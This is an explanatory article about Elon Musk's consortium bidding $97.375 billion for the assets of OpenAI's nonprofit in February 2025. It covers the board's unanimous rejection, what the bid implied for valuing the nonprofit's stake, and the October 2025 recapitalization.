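# The 2025 Musk-led bid for OpenAI's nonprofit and its rejection

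## What OpenAI's nonprofit owned and why its price mattered in early 2025

On 10 February 2025 Elon Musk and a group of investors offered $97.375 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, turned the offer down the same day, and the nonprofit's board rejected it unanimously on 14 February. Musk had helped to found OpenAI and left in 2018, and at the time of the bid he owned a competitor and was suing OpenAI. OpenAI was preparing a restructuring in which the nonprofit would exchange what it owned for shares, and the public bid bore directly on the decision about how many shares it would receive.

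### The charity and the capped-profit company

Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a research laboratory organized as a Delaware charity, OpenAI, Inc. (the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025). Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. As a charity, the nonprofit has no shareholders. Under its founding certificate, quoted in the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purpose, and no part of its income or assets may benefit a director, an officer or any private person.

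Donations covered only a small part of what OpenAI expected to need. *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024) reports $137 million in cash donations and a 2019 estimate that building AGI would take about $10 billion, much of it for computing power. So in 2019 the nonprofit set up a capped-profit company, a for-profit arm that could take investors' money. Investors and employees would share in its profits up to a fixed limit, and anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* gives the limit as 100 times the original stake, so an investor who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion.

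The nonprofit's board kept control of the new company through an intermediate entity. As Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) explain in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, the nonprofit owned OpenAI GP LLC, which had the power to manage the capped-profit business as its general partner. This let the board govern the whole group whatever the nonprofit's share of the profits. Investors accepted this in writing, and one operating agreement advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

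### Profits above the caps, and control

The nonprofit therefore held two quite different things. One was a claim on money. When it moved assets into the capped-profit company in 2019, it received a capped stake of its own in return, on top of its right to everything above the investors' caps. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, put the capped stake at the fair market value of the assets transferred, on the strength of an independent valuation. (Fair market value is the price that a willing, informed buyer and seller would agree on, neither being forced to deal.)

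The claim's value by early 2025 is much harder to estimate. An investor with a 100-times cap had to collect 100 times its investment before any of its share passed to the nonprofit, so the right to the excess was worth an enormous amount if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history and little otherwise. According to Transformer, valuation experts could not say whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. The San Francisco Foundation and its fellow petitioners calculated that, after Microsoft and the other investors took their shares, the nonprofit would receive no profits for years and then at most 2 percent for the foreseeable future.

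The other asset was control of the business. The board could put the mission ahead of profit even if the company never earned anything, and investors had no right to complain. If OpenAI built AGI, the board could decide what became of it, because Microsoft's contract gave Microsoft no right to that technology. The open letter *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025) treated this control as the nonprofit's most important possession. In its letter to California, OpenAI instead named the capped and residual stakes as the nonprofit's principal assets and discussed control as a matter of governance.

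In ordinary takeovers, buyers pay a control premium, an extra amount for the power to run an enterprise beyond the value of a share in its profits. Michael Labriola, a lawyer who had advised another AI company on its funding, told Transformer that removing the charity's control would significantly raise OpenAI's value to investors. In October 2024, Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, put the premium at $30 billion or more, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025).

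However, when the board used its power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees backed him, most of them threatening to leave, and he was back within days. A power that its holder cannot exercise is worth less than it looks on paper, and Rose Chan Loui, who directs UCLA's programme on nonprofit law, speculated to Transformer that the nonprofit might already have lost control in practice. But the nonprofit still had the legal right to control OpenAI, and investors were bargaining hard to remove that right, which they would hardly have done if they had thought it worthless.

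### The December 2024 plan

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced plans to turn the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company that has ordinary shares and whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit would swap its interest for shares in the PBC "at a fair valuation determined by independent financial advisors". OpenAI promised this would create one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history.

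OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the PBC would "run and control" the operations and business, while the nonprofit would hire staff and pursue charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. The Markup noted that OpenAI had stopped short of saying outright that control would move, but most specialists read it that way. Chan Loui, writing for the economics site ProMarket, described a structure "turned on its head", with the controlling parent reduced to a typical corporate foundation. The change would also have weakened public enforcement. The nonprofit's directors owe a duty to its charitable purpose that a state attorney general can enforce in court. In a PBC, as Hedley and colleagues pointed out, only shareholders can sue over the balance between profit and public benefit, and shareholders mostly want it to favor profit.

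Investors wanted the change because returns on ordinary shares are not capped and they know how to value such shares. In October 2024 they put $6.6 billion into OpenAI, at a valuation of $157 billion, on condition that the company repay the money with 9 percent interest if it did not change its structure within two years. In the next round, in spring 2025, $20 billion depended on OpenAI completing the change by the end of that year, according to Chan Loui. OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to join its recent rounds because of its structure.

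All this explains well why OpenAI wanted to abolish the caps, but less well why it wanted to remove the nonprofit's control. OpenAI's stated reason was that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who financed the mission. Hedley and colleagues replied that the board could already consider those interests whenever doing so served the mission, but could not favour them at the mission's expense. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped this part of the plan and kept the nonprofit in charge, which suggests that the change investors required was a conventional share structure. In February, though, the nonprofit still stood to lose control, and what it should get in return was undecided.

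### Why the price was a legal matter

A charity may sell its assets but may not give them away for private gain. If investors took over profits that had belonged to the nonprofit, the nonprofit had to receive full market value in return. Chan Loui and her UCLA colleague Jill Horwitz argued in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025), published three days after Musk's offer, that full value had to include compensation for the loss of control. Karen Blackistone, general counsel of an investment firm, disagreed, telling Transformer that no rule obliged a buyer to pay for control separately from the nonprofit's share of the company's value. OpenAI said the nonprofit would receive shares in exchange for its economic interest. Hedley and colleagues observed that this description put no dollar figure on control.

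They also thought that price was the wrong question. The nonprofit's purpose is to see that AGI benefits humanity, and they argued that no sum could buy back the influence it would give up by selling. They compared the plan to a nuclear-safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. Chan Loui and Horwitz pointed out that before a charity can redirect its assets to a new purpose, a court normally has to find that the old purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful, and the new purpose has to be as close as possible to the old one. OpenAI's position, as Chan Loui understood it, was that it was changing only its activities and would go on benefiting humanity with the proceeds. If OpenAI was right, the dispute was about price.

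Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, could enforce these rules because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and California's, Rob Bonta, could do so because it operates and holds its assets in California. Both had started asking questions before Musk made his offer. Jennings wrote to OpenAI in October 2024 to request a review of any deal before it closed, according to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024). Bonta's office wrote on 6 December, asking how OpenAI meant to transfer assets out of the nonprofit and what those assets were worth. California's *Corporations Code section 5913* requires a charity to give the attorney general 20 days' written notice before it disposes of substantially all its assets, although in its May letter OpenAI set aside, without conceding, the question of whether California or Delaware law governed. Either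 attorney general could sue if they thought the price too low. When Jennings cleared a revised deal in October 2025, she listed the fair financial treatment of the nonprofit among her three main concerns (Delaware News, 2025), which shows that price was part of the review.

California also had a precedent in Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and eventually gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations.

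### The same people on both sides

Each percentage point of the company that went to the nonprofit would leave one less for investors and employees. In a normal sale, the seller's advisers would negotiate over that point with the buyer's advisers. Here, the nonprofit's board would accept the price on behalf of the charity while also controlling the company offering it. Altman sat on that board and ran the company. He denied reports that he would receive a 7 percent stake in the PBC. Chan Loui told Transformer that the directors were commonly understood to be "friendly to Sam Altman", and that those who had tried to protect the nonprofit's purpose in 2023 had left.

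OpenAI had some safeguards against this. A majority of the board was independent, and under rules announced in 2019 only directors without a financial stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. Outside advisers would set the valuation. Critics thought these safeguards were weak, partly because a director counted as independent if they held no equity in the for-profit company, even if they had interests in one of OpenAI's business partners. Chan Loui and Horwitz wanted a majority with no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners. Public Citizen went further and argued that the money should not go to the existing nonprofit at all. On 29 January 2025, a coalition of Californian charities asked Bonta to intervene (San Francisco Foundation, *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets*, 2025). By April it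 was calling for the assets to be transferred to a separate, independent charity.

In January 2025, Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, wrote to both attorneys general asking them to arrange competitive bidding so that a market would set the value of the charity's assets, Deccan Herald (2025) reported. OpenAI's spokesperson called the request "lawfare". The following month, a group led by Musk bid for the nonprofit.

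### Musk's position

Musk had his own interests in the charity's future. He had co-chaired its first board and, according to Toberoff, gave about $45 million between the founding and 2018. OpenAI (2025) alleged in counterclaims filed against him that April that he had pledged up to $1 billion. It also alleged that in 2017 he demanded majority ownership and the post of chief executive in a planned for-profit company, then proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla. His co-founders refused, and he resigned from the board in February 2018. This account comes from his opponent in a lawsuit, but it quotes his emails at length. In March 2023 he started xAI, which competes directly with OpenAI.

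Musk sued in 2024, first in a California state court and then, in August, in federal court, alleging that OpenAI had betrayed the charitable purpose for which he had donated. In November he added xAI as a plaintiff. He also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would halt the restructuring until the case was decided. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard argument on 4 February 2025, six days before the bid. *Elon Musk-led group proposes buying OpenAI for $97.4 billion* (O'Brien, 2025) reported that she called it a "stretch" to claim that Musk would suffer irreparable harm, but also said that his account was plausible and that a jury should hear it. She thought another part of the request went too far, telling Toberoff that its wording "would effectively have me running the business", according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit*.

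The judge denied the injunction on 4 March. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) covers four requests, one of which concerned the restructuring. For that request, Musk had to show that his gifts had probably created a charitable trust whose terms OpenAI was now breaking. He had no contract, only emails, some of which contained reassurances from Altman about the nonprofit structure. The judge found the emails "highly suggestive" but also noted evidence that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. She called his chances of success a "toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

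The rest of her reasoning was more favourable to Musk. She wrote that if a trust existed, the public interest and the balance of fairness would both favour stopping the conversion, and that using the public's money to fund a charity's change into a for-profit company does cause irreparable harm. She offered a trial on that claim as early as autumn 2025, and the case reached a jury in 2026. In April 2025, Bonta's office declined to join the suit, saying it did not see how Musk's action served the public interest (Reuters, *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2025).

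Before Gonzalez Rogers ruled, OpenAI raised the offer with her, arguing that Musk could not consistently oppose a transfer of the charity's assets and offer to buy them. Musk's lawyers called the offer "entirely irrelevant". Her decision did not depend on it, but she remarked in a footnote that it undermined his claim of irreparable harm.

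## What the consortium offered and how OpenAI refused

### The buyers, the assets and the price

The offer was a letter of intent, which sets out a would-be buyer's proposed terms before the two sides negotiate a contract. Musk's lawyer, Toberoff (2025), wrote it on 10 February and addressed it to all ten directors of the nonprofit, including Altman. The last of its four pages covers price, financing and timing.

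Toberoff wrote on behalf of seven named buyers "and others". The seven were xAI and six investment firms: Baron Capital Group, Valor Management, Atreides Management, Vy Fund III, Emanuel Capital Management (the firm of Ari Emanuel, chief executive of the entertainment company Endeavor) and Eight Partners VC (the firm of Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, better known as 8VC). A person close to Musk told CNBC that everyone in the group was a Musk loyalist, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Sam Altman tells OpenAI staff that board hasn't seen 'anything official'* (2025). Courthouse News reported from the 2026 trial that Musk also texted Meta founder Mark Zuckerberg to see if he wanted to take part.

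The letter does not state how much any buyer would contribute or mention Musk by name. Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk sets May 10 deadline*, reported that Musk had signed it, but the buyers' signature lines are blank in the copy in the court file.

The buyers wanted "all assets" of the nonprofit. They could not buy the nonprofit itself because only another nonprofit can own one, as Jill Horwitz explained to Goldman (2025) in *Elon Musk's OpenAI bid creates a legal maze and investor uncertainty*. But the nonprofit's assets included its rights to profits and OpenAI GP LLC, through which it managed the capped-profit business, so buying them all would have given the buyers control of that business. Clark and Metz (2025), in *Altman says 'no thank you' to reported Musk bid for OpenAI*, cite a Wall Street Journal report that xAI might then merge with OpenAI.

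The charity would have kept its board and legal purpose after the sale, and would have held about $97 billion in cash. Michael Wyland, a specialist in nonprofit governance, told Goldman that the charity would have had to spend the money on its mission, and that Musk would have had no control over its board unless the contract gave him some.

Toberoff wrote that the buyers "would expect to acquire" the assets for approximately $97.375 billion and anticipated paying entirely in cash. They based the figure on OpenAI's past results and the projections they could obtain. They also assumed that OpenAI's public statements about the nonprofit's ownership and "complete control" of the for-profit companies were accurate. They kept the option of paying less if Microsoft or another investor turned out to hold rights that limited this control.

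Closing the deal would not depend on third-party debt, so the buyers could not cite a bank's refusal to lend as a reason to withdraw. This did not show that they had the money, and OpenAI later emphasized the lack of evidence that they did.

### What the letter would have bound anyone to do

Neither side would have been bound to a sale until both had signed a "definitive agreement", which alone would have set the terms. The deal also depended on any necessary approvals, which would have involved the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

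The proposal was also subject to due diligence, the inspection that comes before most acquisitions. The buyers wanted a complete legal, financial and tax review of the nonprofit and its for-profit companies, including an audit. They also wanted to examine OpenAI's financial projections closely and hold detailed discussions with management. They alone would judge whether the results were satisfactory, and they expected to close the deal within 30 days of finishing due diligence.

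If OpenAI had countersigned, it would have had to open its facilities, books and records to the buyers, make relevant staff available on reasonable request, and keep running the business in the ordinary way in the meantime. The buyers would have taken on no comparable duty and no commitment to buy. Each side would have paid its own costs, and disputes would have gone to courts in Texas. The letter provides for no deposit and no fee if the buyers walked away. It also has no confidentiality clause, although one of the buyers competed directly with OpenAI. OpenAI could have insisted on such a clause before letting anybody in.

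The letter would expire on 10 May 2025, or sooner if the parties signed a definitive agreement or agreed to stop, or if OpenAI declined in writing to negotiate.

Toberoff told the Wall Street Journal that the group was "prepared to match or exceed any bids higher than their own", a statement that OpenAI later quoted in its counterclaims. This widely reported promise was not in the letter, and it had no ceiling and no legal force. It was consistent with the request for competitive bidding that Toberoff had made to the two attorneys general in January. He wrote to them again about the bid. In a statement quoted by Business Standard, he said the value of the charity's assets "cannot be determined by insiders negotiating on both sides of the same table".

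### Altman's dismissal

Altman replied the same day on X, the social network Musk had bought in 2022, when it was called Twitter. He wrote "No thank you" and offered to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion, a tenth of the consortium's bid and less than a quarter of the $44 billion Musk had paid. Musk called him a swindler. That day Altman also told employees that the board intended to make clear it had no interest in the "supposed bid", according to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO says board will reject Musk's $97 billion offer*.

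On Tuesday 11 February, Altman was in Paris for an AI summit. Asked on stage whether OpenAI was for sale, he said "no". He told Axios that "OpenAI's mission is not for sale" and that a competitor who could not beat the company in the market wanted to buy it instead, as EMARKETER's *OpenAI's Sam Altman rejects $97 billion takeover bid* reported. In an interview with Bloomberg, he said of Musk, "Probably his whole life is from a position of insecurity," and added that he felt for him and wished he would compete by building a better product.

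In a second, more careful message to staff, which CNBC obtained, Altman wrote that the company had not received "anything official" and described Musk's actions as tactics meant to weaken a successful rival. He also reassured employees that "our structure exists to ensure that no individual can take control of OpenAI". This fairly described OpenAI's structure in February 2025, which the company was trying to change.

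Toberoff replied that he had emailed the letter on Monday to William Savitt and Sarah Eddy, OpenAI's outside lawyers in the Musk case, "for transmission to their client". He said the buyers could not control whether Altman had shown it to the other directors. Both accounts may be accurate, since the lawyers could have received the letter without the board receiving it.

Altman had no power to refuse the bid. The decision belonged to the board, as Horwitz told Goldman. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law at UCLA, told CNBC that the directors "would need to consider a bid even if they didn't invite it". Musk's lawyers soon complained in court that Altman had rejected the offer on the board's behalf before the board had seen it. They were probably right about the order of events, but Altman's posts and interviews had no legal effect, and the offer remained open until the directors dealt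 with it.

### The filings of 12 February

On Wednesday both sides took the bid to Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who had not yet ruled on Musk's request for an injunction. OpenAI asked her to add the letter of intent to the record. Musk's case rested on the claim that the charity's assets could not be "transferred away" for "private gain", and OpenAI argued that he was now proposing such a transfer to himself and his fellow investors. It said this showed that his request for an injunction was "an improper bid to undermine a competitor", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Elon Musk's $97 billion offer for OpenAI's assets lands in Oakland*.

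Musk's lawyers responded the same day, arguing that the offer would matter only if the judge refused the injunction and OpenAI went ahead with its conversion with the approval of the tax authorities and both attorneys general. They said Musk would withdraw the bid if the board would preserve the charity's mission and "take the 'for-sale' sign off its assets by halting its conversion". Otherwise, they argued, the charity should receive what a buyer with no ties to the seller would pay, as Reuters' *Musk will pull OpenAI bid if ChatGPT maker remains non-profit, lawyers say* (2025) reported.

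Taken by itself, this position is coherent, since someone can believe both that a charity should keep its assets and that it should get the best price on offer if it parts with them. When Savitt cross-examined him about the bid at the 2026 trial, Musk put it more bluntly: "They were trying to steal a charity, and we were trying to stop them."

It does not fully answer OpenAI, however. Musk objected to the technology passing into private hands as well as to the price, and a sale to xAI and a group of investment firms would also have put it in private hands. Toberoff told CNBC that it was time for OpenAI to become again "the open-source, safety-focused force for good it once was". The letter of intent was the obvious place for the buyers to commit themselves to that, but it contains no commitment on open source, safety or the charity's mission.

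### The board's review and its answer

Bret Taylor, who chaired the nonprofit's board, had been chairman of Twitter in 2022 when Musk agreed to buy it and then tried to back out. Twitter's board sued to make Musk complete the purchase.

The known details of the board's review of the bid come from OpenAI's counterclaims. The board discussed the letter and what to do if Musk escalated his efforts to gain control. It commissioned legal and financial analyses of the terms, and senior employees briefed the directors. OpenAI listed these steps to show the burden the bid had imposed, so it had a reason to make the work sound substantial. It also wrote in the same passage that it had recognized the bid as a feint. The board voted four days after the letter, and Altman had told staff on the first of those days what the answer would be. The directors were probably strongly inclined to refuse from the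 start and used the review to check that they had the right to.

OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the bid on 14 February. Its chair, Bret Taylor, said in a statement that "OpenAI is not for sale" and called the offer Musk's "latest attempt to disrupt his competition". He added that any reorganization would strengthen the nonprofit and its mission.

Savitt sent the formal refusal to Toberoff. Thurrott's *OpenAI Formally Rejects Buyout Offer* quotes the main passage. Savitt wrote that Wednesday's court filing had added "new material conditions" to the proposal, and that the bid was therefore "in fact not a bid at all". He also wrote that the proposal, "even as first presented", was "not in the best interests of OAI's mission".

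The filing made the offer conditional on OpenAI going ahead with the conversion, which the letter had not mentioned. That made the first ground a good debating point, but OpenAI lost little by the change because the buyers had always been free to walk away. The second ground was the one that mattered legally, because it would have held even if Musk had dropped his condition, and like the first, it was not that the price was too low.

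The letter ended under its terms when OpenAI refused in writing to negotiate. The 10 May date no longer applied, and OpenAI owed the buyers nothing.

Taylor discussed the bid again on 12 May 2026, when he testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company* (Hairsine, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I was surprised." He explained that a group of for-profit investors was proposing to acquire the nonprofit, which "felt contradictory to the spirit of the lawsuit". His testimony matches the argument OpenAI's lawyers had made two days after the letter arrived. It is weak evidence of what the directors discussed in private, since OpenAI had by then been making the same argument for 15 months, but the board's public statements from February 2025 don't conflict with it.

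### Why a charity's board may turn down the money

Cash paid for an ordinary company goes to its shareholders, so directors who refuse a high price have to explain why the shareholders are better off without it. Twitter's board was in that position in 2022. OpenAI's nonprofit has no shareholders, and $97 billion paid to it would have made none of its directors or members richer. The sale would have replaced one set of charitable assets with another, and the board had to decide which would do more for the mission.

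During the week of the bid, Andrew Nussbaum, a lawyer for the board, said that the directors' "sole fiduciary duty" was to the mission and that it was "not up to a competitor" to decide what served it (Ghaffary and Metz, 2025, *'OpenAI is not for sale'*). Robert Bartlett, who teaches corporate law at Stanford, thought the board was "on perfectly solid footing to say no", but warned that it could not then ignore the bid when valuing the nonprofit's assets.

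Nell Minow, a corporate governance adviser, went further. She told Meyer (2025), in *Bret Taylor faced off against Elon Musk in the Twitter takeover drama*, that the directors would need "a reason that has nothing to do with money" to hand OpenAI to someone with different goals, even if they were struggling to stay solvent. This seems slightly too strong, because money can serve a mission. A charity with $97 billion could have paid for a great deal of safety research, though it would have had no more say over OpenAI's models than any other wealthy foundation.

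The duty to the mission also limits the reasons directors can have for refusing a bid. Charles Elson, a corporate governance specialist at the University of Delaware, told Meyer that they had to leave "personal concerns at the door". Refusing because Altman and Musk disliked each other would not have met that standard. The board needed reasons to think this buyer would serve the mission badly, and in its public answer on 14 February it gave few beyond the fact that Musk was a competitor.

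In its April counterclaims, OpenAI also cited an October 2024 study of AI companies' risk management that gave xAI zero out of five, Musk's dismissal of more than 6,000 Twitter employees within six months of buying the company, and reports that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had given users detailed instructions for making chemical weapons. The study and the dismissals were public when the directors met, but the Grok reports date from late February, after the vote, so they cannot have influenced it.

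### Whether OpenAI was for sale

"Not for sale" was useful to OpenAI both legally and as a slogan. Rose Chan Loui told Goldman that once an organization says it is considering a sale, it must at least consider unsolicited offers from outsiders. She thought this was a problem for OpenAI because it was trying to acquire the nonprofit's assets itself.

The December 2024 plan made that difficulty real. Under the plan, the nonprofit would exchange its rights to profits for shares in the PBC and, as the NZ Herald reported, give up its governance of OpenAI. The consortium had asked for these same assets, and exchanging assets for shares still means disposing of them for payment.

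OpenAI answered that nobody was converting or selling the nonprofit. In the counterclaims, it described a change in which the nonprofit "would continue to exist" and would share in the financial success of a PBC "serving the exact same mission". OpenAI also stressed that the board was still deliberating and had not committed to any restructuring.

Much of this is right. eWeek reported that Musk told an audience in Dubai on 13 February that OpenAI was trying to "completely delete the nonprofit". That claim was false. The two transactions also differed, because shares would have let the nonprofit gain if OpenAI prospered and keep a tie to the company it had created, while the consortium's cash would have done neither.

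But OpenAI's answer addressed the nonprofit's existence and income, not the harder question of control. Under the plan as it stood in February, the nonprofit would have lost control of OpenAI whether it accepted Musk's money or the PBC's shares. *Not for Private Gain* objected to that loss of control in the restructuring, and the objection applied equally to a sale to xAI. The mission therefore gave a board that meant to keep control an excellent reason to refuse Musk. If the board intended to give up control, it could still prefer one recipient to another, but it was then choosing between forms of payment and would find it hard to avoid comparing the amounts.

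OpenAI also had a practical reason to reconsider. Its structure protected it from a hostile buyer, and a PBC with ordinary voting shares would have lost much of that protection. On 18 February, four days after the rejection, Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* that the company was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights in the restructured business, partly to fend off another bid from Musk.

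## Whether the bid raised the price of the nonprofit's stake

### How a refused offer can still affect a price

OpenAI's board could reject the bid, but it still had to show that the nonprofit would receive fair market value in the restructuring. That was hard because nobody had ever sold the nonprofit's rights. OpenAI planned to rely on independent financial advisers, but expert estimates of the profit rights ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, so honest advisers could have reached very different figures. An attorney general who thought their figure was too low would have had no market price to compare it with.

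The bid set a price floor for the nonprofit's stake, or something close to one. Ellen Aprill noted in *Elon Musk Leads $97.4 Billion Bid to Control OpenAI* (2025) that if the nonprofit accepted less from OpenAI than the consortium had offered, it might have to explain to state regulators why it had rejected the higher bid. She called this "an enormous complication for the current plan". Nolan (2025) pointed out in *Elon Musk's $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI could cause problems* that California could block the deal if it judged OpenAI's price too low compared with Musk's. OpenAI could lower that risk by giving the nonprofit more shares, at its investors' expense.

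On 7 January, Toberoff asked the attorneys general to arrange competitive bidding (Toonkel and Jin, 2025), which would have produced such a comparison. Neither held an auction, but five weeks later one bidder, the consortium, made its price public.

The price also had room to rise. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* explains why with invented numbers. In its example, OpenAI is worth $30 billion under the nonprofit's control and $100 billion without it, and a new company offers the nonprofit 40 percent of its shares in exchange for OpenAI. Those shares would be worth $40 billion, so the nonprofit would gain $10 billion, and the new company's other owners would hold $60 billion in shares they paid nothing for. On these numbers, which leave out OpenAI's existing investors, any share between 30 and 100 percent would leave both sides at least as well off as before. A charity with a tough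 negotiator would push toward the top of that range, but the board of OpenAI's nonprofit also controlled the company on the other side, so outside pressure mattered more than usual.

### What the nonprofit was expected to receive

According to Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI*, The Information reported in October 2024 that OpenAI planned to give the nonprofit at least 25 percent of the new company, a stake then worth $37.5 billion. In late January 2025 the Financial Times put the likely amount at around $30 billion and said the price was not final. Many of the experts Obsolete consulted thought this was far too low. SFist (2025) and Astral Codex Ten both used $40 billion. On 18 February, Nolan wrote that Altman had reportedly suggested paying about half of what Musk offered, which would be just under $49 billion.

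These figures all came from press reports, not formal proposals. They also need converting into percentages, because OpenAI meant to pay in shares. Investors had valued the company at $157 billion in October 2024. By the time of the bid, OpenAI was negotiating a funding round of up to $40 billion, led by the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, at a valuation of as much as $300 billion.

| Figure for the nonprofit's assets | Amount | Share of $157 billion | Share of $300 billion |
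|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, January 2025 | $30 billion | 19% | 10% |
| The Information, October 2024 | $37.5 billion | 24% | 12.5% |
| SFist and Astral Codex Ten | $40 billion | 25% | 13% |
| The consortium's bid | $97.375 billion | 62% | 32.5% |

The bid was therefore two to three times what the press had led people to expect. To match it in shares, OpenAI would have had to give the nonprofit a clear majority of the company at the older valuation, or about a third at the newer one. Toonkel and Jin had this in mind when they wrote that the nonprofit might end up with "a large and possibly controlling stake".

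Both percentages probably understate how generous the bid was, because the $157 billion valuation assumed that OpenAI would change its structure. The consortium was bidding for rights in the company as it stood, which was presumably worth less.

### The argument for a price floor

Much of the early commentary concluded that Musk had made the restructuring more expensive, whether or not he meant to buy anything. Ghaffary and Metz wrote that he "may have just raised the floor" for what OpenAI had to give the nonprofit. Nolan thought OpenAI would now struggle to justify paying less than $97 billion. The business journalist Dan Primack called the bid "partially a troll, and partially setting a price" in a post quoted by SFist. SFist argued that even an unserious offer would push the price up, because Musk was rich enough to follow through.

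Astral Codex Ten argued more narrowly that the bid made $40 billion much harder to defend, though it did not set a minimum price. Attorneys general rarely second-guess a board's decisions, it said, and tend to step in only when a price is indefensible. But it is not obvious that an honest board would refuse $97 billion and then take $40 billion from its own chief executive's company. The board could reply that keeping Musk away from powerful AI was worth losing $57 billion, though that would have been awkward to argue while the board itself planned to give up control.

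### Why the figure was weak evidence of value

The bid did not set a price floor in the strict sense, because the consortium was never obliged to pay. Its conditional cash offer lapsed when the board refused it, so the directors could no longer have accepted it when OpenAI settled the nonprofit's share in October.

The buyers also lacked OpenAI's internal figures. Fair market value assumes an informed buyer, but the consortium had not yet reviewed the company's projections, as it planned to do. After that review, it might have lowered its offer or withdrawn. The investors discussing a $300 billion valuation had probably seen more of the company's figures.

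The bid is even harder to interpret because Musk is a competitor. He might have been willing to pay extra to merge OpenAI with xAI or to slow OpenAI down, and neither benefit would be worth anything to an ordinary investor. Valuers usually try to exclude what an asset is worth to one particular buyer.

The bid was a single sum for both the nonprofit's claim on profits and its control of the business. Public Citizen's Robert Weissman had put the control premium at $30 billion or more. Subtracting $30 billion leaves about $67 billion for the profit rights, or 22 percent of a $300 billion company. This estimate is rough, because Weissman was campaigning against the restructuring and his figure was a minimum. But the control premium would have had to be nearly $60 billion for the rest of the bid to match the $40 billion reported in the press.

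These objections are strong enough to rule out $97.375 billion as a minimum price. But a regulator would still naturally have asked why OpenAI's advisers had arrived at less than half that amount.

### The May 2025 change of plan

In April the San Francisco Foundation and its fellow petitioners cited the bid when they asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to have the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit properly valued. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business after all. Ten days later its lawyers argued that because control was not changing hands, Musk's offer "would have no relevance even had that bid been genuine". They called the offer a "spoiler", a word taken from an Economist article whose headline described the bid as a headache for Altman.

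OpenAI was partly right, because if the nonprofit kept control, it didn't need to be compensated for losing it, and the part of the bid that paid for control was no longer relevant to the comparison. But the same letter confirmed that the nonprofit would exchange its economic interests for shares in the PBC. The consortium had offered to buy those interests too, so its price was still some evidence of their value.

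The decision to keep control was probably worth more to the nonprofit than any change to its percentage, so it matters whether the bid contributed to it. OpenAI considered special voting rights just after rejecting Musk, which is some evidence that the bid did. Pressure from the two states is the better-documented cause. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by Kathleen Jennings and Bonta. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025) reports that their lawyers had insisted that OpenAI's public mission survive the restructuring. Regulators may overstate their own influence, but OpenAI also credited its talks with both offices.

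### The October 2025 recapitalization

Before the terms were final, a person familiar with the plan told reporters that the nonprofit would get a stake worth more than $100 billion, and that this minimum could rise. The South China Morning Post calculated that $100 billion would be roughly 20 percent of OpenAI at the $500 billion valuation then expected from a sale of employees' shares. Musk's bid of $97.375 billion would have been 19.5 percent of the same valuation. OpenAI's minimum was just above the consortium's price. This is the most suggestive sign that somebody was using the bid as a benchmark, but it is weak evidence because $100 billion is also a round number.

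The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the new PBC, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The board approved the terms unanimously, on the advice of independent financial advisers.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later at a set price. It pays out if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the Foundation gets more shares the further the price has risen. Starting from a valuation of $500 billion and ignoring any new shares, a tenfold rise would make OpenAI worth $5 trillion. OpenAI describes the extra equity only as "significant". The warrant partly replaces the nonprofit's old right to profits above the caps,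 which also paid only if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable.

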